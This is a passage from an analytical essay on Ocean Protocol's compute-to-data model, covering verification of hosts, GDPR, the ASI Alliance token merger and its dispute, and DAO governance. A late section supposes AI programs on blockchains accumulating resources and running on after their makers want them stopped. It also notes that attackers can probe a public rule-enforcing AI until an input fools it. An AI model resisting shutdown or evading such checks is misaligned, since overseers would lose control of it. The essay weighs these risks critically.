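McConaghy answered that the companies could calculate their updates at the same time. That would work for a single round, since they could all start from the same random parameters, which contain nobody's data. But training usually takes many rounds, and after the first one the shared parameters carry traces of every company's data, so the dishonest engineer at Daimler is a real danger in the system McConaghy proposed.

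The final model is just as hard to decentralize. McConaghy conceded that a model of any real size could not run on a blockchain. He suggested putting it in one carmaker's data centre and giving each company a key for a limited number of queries. The keys would control requests made through the software, but an administrator at the data centre could still copy the parameters.

Moving the orchestration to a blockchain would end Google's control of it but would not hide the updates, because, as Allen and colleagues note, blockchains do not keep data confidential by themselves. Secure aggregation does hide them. As Ted describes it, each participant encrypts its contribution, and the system combines the encrypted values to get only the overall result. Google could then run the orchestration without seeing anyone's individual update, but it would still decide which program runs, who takes part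 and who receives the model. McConaghy's case for sharing control is stronger here, though it is now more about power than privacy.

### Checking the host's work

Bob worries instead that a host could run his algorithm on a tenth of the records, or on invented ones, and send back a plausible model.

Ocean has claimed for years that it solves this problem. According to the whitepaper, compute-to-data "gives proof that algorithms were properly executed". In August 2025 Ocean Protocol went further, announcing "cryptographic proofs that your job ran exactly as specified" and a smart contract that pays the host once the proof is verified.

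Yet none of the 36 steps in Ocean's documented workflow produces such a proof. The workflow uses the blockchain only when the Provider checks that Bob has paid. Mafrur finds the same gap across AI token projects, where the computation happens off-chain and users have to trust whoever performs it. He writes that holding the payment in escrow or tracking the host's reputation reduces the risk but cannot guarantee a correct result. Ocean Network does both, and it releases the payment when a job is marked successful, which does not establish that the result is correct.

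A host could also record on the blockchain that it had done the job properly. Nobody could alter the record afterwards, but it might have been false from the start. Ocean says that owners also register a hash of their dataset. Anyone able to compare the file with its hash could detect a later substitution, but Bob cannot do this because he never sees the file.

Secure hardware would give him better evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. It can also issue a signed certificate identifying the program. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI company's customers use software that checks the certificate before sending any data, and does not connect if the environment is not genuine or is running unexpected code. Smart contracts on the Sui blockchain can also check certificates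 signed by Amazon's cloud service, according to Sui's *What is Nautilus?*

Ocean's partners have tried this approach. McConaghy's 2021 slides include Drive & Stake, a vehicle-data project that combined compute-to-data with Intel's SGX secure hardware. Such hardware could also protect a shared model while it was at Daimler.

The main drawback is a new dependence on the chip's maker. Akash Network, which rents out decentralized computing power, says its customers then rely on the chip working as the manufacturer specifies. Akash's own supply of suitable machines is still at an early stage. Cohere warns that physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, remain possible. These attacks matter more on a network like Ocean's, where the host may be a stranger who keeps the machine at home.

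Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The host attaches a proof that a given program turned a given input into the output, and Allen and colleagues note that checking it usually takes far less work than repeating the computation. Producing the proof takes much more work than checking it. Cryptographic methods therefore suit simple calculations but are still too slow for many large jobs, such as training language models, for which secure hardware is the practical choice.

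Neither method checks the accuracy of Alice's records or makes the output private. A proof that the host had correctly averaged nine salaries would also assure an attacker that the average was correct.

### European data-protection law

Ocean Protocol's product page *Compute-to-Data* says that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires sensitive data "to stay on European soil", and that compute-to-data makes this easy. The GDPR has no such general rule. It restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area but permits them, for example, under standard contracts or to countries whose protections the European Commission considers adequate.

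Even when the data stays in place, running an algorithm on patients' records counts as processing them, so Alice's hospital still needs a legal basis and a further justification for using health data, and in most cases it has to inform the patients. The whitepaper claims only that keeping a single copy of the data in place makes compliance easier, which is reasonable because the hospital has fewer copies to protect and delete.

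A model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, according to a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, either directly or through queries, using any means they are reasonably likely to try. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and the board mentions differential privacy among the measures that can help.

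If Bob's model fails the test, he has taken personal data out of the hospital even though the records never moved. He would need his own legal basis for using the model, and the rules on data transfers would apply if he took it to the United States.

### Whether the method needs a blockchain

Little published evidence shows how well compute-to-data works in practice. McConaghy's slides list Drive & Stake and a demonstrator that the company deltaDAO built for Gaia-X, a European data-sharing initiative, but don't report the number of jobs run or any findings. AgrospAI offers developers a sample algorithm and instructions for writing their own.

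Rutt pointed out a more basic obstacle for the carmakers, which was that Toyota and BMW might record the same drive in incompatible ways, with different names and even different measurements. McConaghy said that sellers would have an incentive to adopt a common format, and that the MOBI consortium, whose members made 80 percent of the world's cars, was working towards one. Compute-to-data makes such mismatches harder to spot because the buyer cannot look at the rows.

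OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on health records, is a better-documented example that doesn't use a blockchain. Researchers write code that runs where the records are held, and staff check the results before releasing them. In 2020 its researchers used the records of 17 million adults in England to study who was most likely to die of Covid-19. The idea behind compute-to-data works, at least when the host is trusted and people check the results.

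In Ocean's version, an ordinary payment database could replace the blockchain check without changing the rest of the job. The blockchain lets strangers trade without a shared operator and keeps a public record of who bought access to what. But owners of sensitive data rarely want to deal with strangers. Ocean's own whitepaper gives a medical example in which only accredited European researchers may use the data. To enforce that rule across a marketplace, the marketplace's operator runs a server, provided by Ocean, that checks each user's credentials.

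## Who governs a decentralized AI project

McConaghy hoped that Ocean would one day have no operator. In 2019 he told The Jim Rutt Show that the project would start under central control and give it up gradually. He took the maxim for this approach, "bake slowly", from David Holtzman, who helped design the internet's domain name system. Ocean then ran on a network of approved computers, and McConaghy expected to move it within about a year to one that anyone could join. Most of its software could change only if three out of five keyholders signed, an arrangement called a multisig. The team planned to delete the keys eventually, which would make Ocean a public utility that nobody could own, govern or alter.

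A three-of-five multisig guards against one stolen key or one dishonest signer. Any three signers can approve a change or block one by refusing. But the signers have to be independent, because if three of them work for the same employer, that employer controls the multisig.

Deleting the keys has a drawback too, because nobody can then repair a bug directly. The remaining option is a hard fork, in which someone publishes a modified version of the software and persuades the people running the network to switch. McConaghy thought hard forks were a healthy way for a divided community to split, but too laborious for a young system that needs frequent repairs. Ethereum went through a hard fork in 2016, after an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that had raised about $150 million. Most of the network adopted a version of the ledger that gave investors their money back.

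Ocean's history suggests that governance involves more than how the software gets upgraded, because control of the code is separate from control of the ledger, the machines and the treasury. McConaghy, however, told Rutt that every question of governance comes down to how the software gets upgraded.

The ledger is more decentralized than the code or the machines. The OCEAN token is recorded on Ethereum, which nobody at Ocean can rewrite. According to Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token*, the foundation behind the project gave up all control of the token's contract code in mid-2023, so it can no longer issue more OCEAN. The machines belong to data owners, people who run Providers and companies that rent out processors, any of whom can switch off their own.

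By the time nobody could change the OCEAN token any more, a small number of keyholders controlled more than half of the supply. According to ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, which cites Ocean's technical note of May 2023, Ocean created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51 percent of the supply, in a multisig "for community incentives" before it gave up control of the contract. It sent another 77.8 million to the multisig of OceanDAO, which paid for software development and outreach, according to Ocean Protocol's whitepaper.

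### Three projects, one token

In March 2024 Ocean agreed to merge its token with those of Fetch.ai, which builds software agents that trade and negotiate for their users, and SingularityNET, which runs a marketplace for AI services. SingularityNET's founder, Ben Goertzel, was an old friend of McConaghy's, and each man had advised the other's project. The three projects formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance to build a decentralized superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest human. *What Caused the Fetch.ai-Ocean Protocol Dispute?* (Tsentsura, 2025) describes the alliance as a united front against Big Tech's monopoly on AI.

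Fetch.ai's token, FET, became the common currency, and holders could exchange one OCEAN for 0.433226 FET. The projects expected the combined tokens to be worth about $7.5 billion, counting those not yet issued. But they kept their separate companies, staff and treasuries, and had no obligation to build anything together. *Three-Body Problem* (2024), an analysis of the plan by the law firm Mayer Brown, compares the result to a joint venture.

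The proposed council had four members: Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and McConaghy and his co-founder Bruce Pon for Ocean. Admitting a new project, issuing more tokens or amending the constitution required two-thirds of the council and a majority vote of token holders. Two-thirds of the council meant at least three members, so McConaghy and Pon together could block any of these changes. Each project's foundation also had to ratify a decision before it became binding.

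Fetch.ai's token holders voted three times on the merger and SingularityNET needed a supermajority to approve it, but Ocean approved it without asking its token holders.

### Ocean leaves the Alliance

Ocean withdrew its directors and resigned from the Alliance on 9 October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that Ocean wanted independent funding and a way to reduce the supply of OCEAN, by using profits from spin-off companies to buy and destroy tokens. According to Hayes's *Beyond the Token Merger*, published on a news site whose bylines appear to be automated, Ocean also complained that the Alliance's governance was slow and put "show over practical product development". Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute that description.

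The ASI Alliance's directors responded in *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD* that Ocean appeared to have broken its contract. They suspended the "bridge", the smart contract through which people exchanged OCEAN for FET. This also affected token holders who had no part in the dispute. About 270 million OCEAN remained unconverted at 37,334 addresses. Their owners could still sell on some exchanges, but a company board had closed the conversion route the merger promised them.

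The larger dispute was about the community treasury. In late June 2025, OceanDAO's assets moved to Ocean Expeditions, a new Cayman Islands entity with Pon as its only director. On 1 July, Ocean Expeditions converted 661 million OCEAN into 286 million FET, worth $191 million according to Unchained. The legal complaint and Ocean's own account, as the Alliance relays it, both date the conversion to 2025, though some press accounts say July 2024. The analytics firm Bubblemaps traced nearly 270 million of the FET to the exchange Binance or to trading desks that handle large private sales.

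Fetch.ai and three token holders sued McConaghy, Bruce Pon, Christina Pon and three Ocean organizations in New York on 4 November 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, the plaintiffs allege that Ocean led its partners to believe the community tokens were reserved for rewards, then sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the circulating supply, and pushed down the price. Their claims include fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract. They also allege that a small group controlled OceanDAO while Ocean described it as autonomous.

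Ocean denies wrongdoing. Okoth (2025), in *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens*, reports that its foundation called Sheikh's accusations "false, misleading, and libelous". The foundation says that Ocean Expeditions is independent and holds the treasury for the community's benefit, and that neither Ocean Expeditions nor OceanDAO signed the merger agreement. Ocean also alleges that Fetch.ai still owes the bridge 110.9 million FET, which at the agreed rate would be enough to convert about 256 million of the 270 million OCEAN still outstanding. The Alliance's directors were taking legal advice on whether the community could vote to destroy some 110 million FET not yet paid into the bridge.

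Under the merger plan that Mayer Brown analysed, each project kept its own treasury, which supports Ocean's claim that its partners had no right to the money. But the founders' joint Vision Paper of April 2024 favours the other side. It said that around 700 million OCEAN were meant for community incentives and would still serve that purpose after the merger. Even if the tokens never belonged to the Alliance, it is unclear whether Ocean's keyholders were free to convert and sell them.

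Who governs Ocean depends partly on how separate OceanDAO was. The Alliance has asked Ocean to show who chose the keyholders and which vote, if any, authorized the conversion. The Alliance is not neutral, but these are reasonable questions for an organization that calls itself a DAO. The ledger shows which addresses approved a transfer but not whose they are, and Sheikh offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the signers.

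The size of any sale is also uncertain. A case page opened by a user at Bubblemaps (2025) states that Ocean sold more than $100 million of FET, but Bubblemaps said in its own analysis, which Tsentsura quotes, that it could not confirm that Ocean had sold the tokens. Transfers inside an exchange do not appear on the blockchain. Ocean says it raised about $22.4 million. Bubblemaps valued the 270 million FET at $120 million, and at that price $22.4 million would buy about 50 million tokens. Either most of the FET had not been sold, it sold for far less than the market price, or one of the figures is wrong.

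The alleged sales cannot explain most of FET's collapse either. The token traded above $3 in March 2024, and the $191 million valuation implies a price of about $0.67 on the day of the conversion. FET had therefore lost roughly four-fifths of its value before the disputed tokens reached the market. By late October 2025 it had fallen to about $0.26, and sales on the alleged scale could well have contributed to that further drop.

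On 24 October Sheikh offered to drop every legal claim if Ocean returned the tokens, and a mediator said that Ocean was willing, pending a written proposal. Three days later Ocean stated publicly that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, and the lawsuit followed within days. On 25 February 2026 the founders asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that a Manhattan court has no jurisdiction over defendants in Germany and Romania, or over a decentralized organization (Ruscoe, 2026, *$100M AI Token Dump Suit Can't Be Heard In NY, Founders Say*). The coverage listed in Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025) ends with that motion and includes no ruling on whether the allegations are true.

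McConaghy's documented role is formal, first as a proposed member of the council and later as a defendant. Ocean's detailed rebuttals on the Bubblemaps page carry the name of Pon or the foundation.

### Votes, prices and the law

This dispute arose from control of the money, and nobody involved changed Ocean's token contract. Crypto projects usually address this problem by letting token holders vote on how to spend the money.

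Token holders normally get votes in proportion to their holdings, so wealthier holders have more power. If the keyholders of those 719.1 million OCEAN had been free to vote with them, they could have outvoted everyone else combined. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a subtler problem in *Moving beyond coin voting governance* (2021). A person can borrow tokens, vote with them and return them, gaining a say in a project without sharing in its losses.

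OceanDAO's rule that voters must lock up their tokens is a fair answer to the borrowing problem, but it leaves the wealthy in charge. Another proposal, quadratic voting, gives each person votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if she splits the tokens evenly among 100 accounts, each account has 10 votes and she has 1,000 in all. Like Ocean's early reward formula, the rule works only if the system can tell when several accounts belong to the same person. Buterin therefore suggested combining votes with proof that each voter is a distinct human being.

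Shareholders, like token holders, vote according to wealth, but a company's directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and minority shareholders can go to court to enforce their rights. Mayer Brown notes that the Alliance's council had no such duties to token holders, and that the few people with keys to a DAO's wallet are often not legally bound to follow its votes. McConaghy had told Rutt that Facebook had the wrong incentives because it must serve its shareholders, but Ocean's token holders had less protection than those shareholders do. In a review of AI tokens, Mafrur is sceptical of such voting more generally, and concludes that many projects imitate centralized AI services and merely add token payments and governance.

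A tradable token also rewards publicity. FET reached its record price on 28 March 2024, one day after the merger announcement and before the partners had built anything together. Fetch.ai has advertised 2.7 to 3 million agents, but an audit in early 2026 found about 36,000 active on its protocol, according to Hayes. The higher figure seems to count registrations rather than active agents. McConaghy saw a public price as an advantage and called it honest "in a sense" because it gives outsiders a measure of success. The price does eventually fall when a project fails, as FET's did, but by then early holders may have sold to people who believed the announcement.

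Courts have begun to address who is answerable for a DAO. When the US derivatives regulator sued Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, the DAO had no registered agent to receive the papers. The regulator delivered them through the help chat on the DAO's website and announced them in its online forum. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains that the judge treated the DAO as an unincorporated association that could be sued, and also required the regulator to serve two token holders whose identities it knew. A DAO can therefore be brought to court, at least in the United States, and ordinary token holders may be at risk too, since members of an unincorporated group can sometimes be liable for what it does. A foundation or company can shield them, but Mayer Brown warns that it rarely gives them the rights that members of a corporate venture would have.

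### What happens if nobody can switch it off

Misuse would remain a risk even with better voting and clearer law. McConaghy's ideal network cannot turn away any buyer, whether a cancer researcher or someone designing a weapon. He also told Rutt that he was excited by AI programs running on blockchains, where they could own and accumulate resources. Such a program might keep running even if its makers wanted to stop it.

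In practice Ocean is easier to restrain than this suggests, because much of it is off-chain. Alice can refuse to approve Bob's algorithm, a marketplace can check his credentials, and a host can shut down its server. Even an AI with its own wallet would have to run on somebody's machines, since a large model cannot run on a blockchain. But all of these safeguards depend on a person with the power to refuse, so a network that removed every such person would lose them.

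Buterin is more hopeful. In *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* (2024), he suggests that people might one day use cryptography to build a shared AI whose rules prevent misuse, without giving one company control. He considers this a long-term possibility and expects that it could fail in many ways. He also describes a problem with any AI that enforces a network's rules. If the model is secret, users cannot check it, and if it is public, attackers can test inputs on their own copy until one fools it. An emergency stop adds another problem because someone has to decide when to use it, and if that decision rests with three of five key holders, the network again depends on a multisig.

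The case for decentralization is strongest when the operator is the main danger. No company can delete the record of a sale on Ethereum or stop a competitor from buying a datatoken there, and McConaghy wanted the same protection against blocking by governments. This protection does not extend to the data, because a court can still order a server's owner to take a file down.

Public records are also an advantage. Anyone can check that 661,218,319 OCEAN at the agreed rate comes to the 286,456,967 FET described in the complaint. A private company could move the same sum from its treasury without outsiders learning of it for months. Outsiders could trace Ocean's tokens up to the exchange, which brought the dispute into the open but could not settle it.

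Defenders also value the right to leave. Ocean's code is under the Apache 2 licence, and McConaghy told Rutt that anyone could launch their own Ocean "tomorrow". This limits what a bad operator can do, since users who dislike new fees can copy the software and start again. The right to leave would not have helped much in 2025, because a group unhappy with Ocean Expeditions could have copied every contract and still had none of the 286 million FET, the datasets or the machines.

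### Brain-computer interfaces

McConaghy's own answer to the risks of advanced AI is separate from Ocean. In his essay *bci/acc*, he argues that people will need much faster connections between their brains and computers to keep up with superintelligence. The title combines "BCI", for brain-computer interface, with "acc", for acceleration. He considers surgical implants, the approach of Elon Musk's company Neuralink, too slow to reach most people in time. He proposes that companies start with non-surgical devices that people would buy for everyday uses, such as sending messages silently, and improve the connection with each generation of device.

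The connection may not be what holds people back, although the plan assumes it is. Someone reading a difficult proof is usually slowed down by the effort of understanding it, so a faster link to the page would not help much. McConaghy could reply that a close enough connection would let a computer take over part of the thinking. It would then be harder to say how much of the resulting intelligence was human.

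Open data and bci/acc address different fears. Ocean was meant to stop a few companies from keeping AI's benefits to themselves. But spreading data more evenly does nothing to keep people relevant once AI can outperform all of them, and a thousand startups with superintelligent systems could leave humans as far behind as Google could alone. McConaghy implicitly accepts that open data is not enough when he looks to brain-computer interfaces to keep people relevant. His seat on the ASI Alliance's council is harder to reconcile with this view, since the Alliance set out to build the superintelligence he thinks people must learn to compete with.

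The interfaces would also bring back the problems Ocean was designed to solve. Recordings of brain activity would be among the most private data a company could hold, and the firm that sold the most devices would have the most recordings. Compute-to-data could protect them by keeping them on the owner's device, provided the results revealed nothing private. Someone would still have to supply the device's updates, so McConaghy's remark that governance comes down to who can upgrade the software seems about right.
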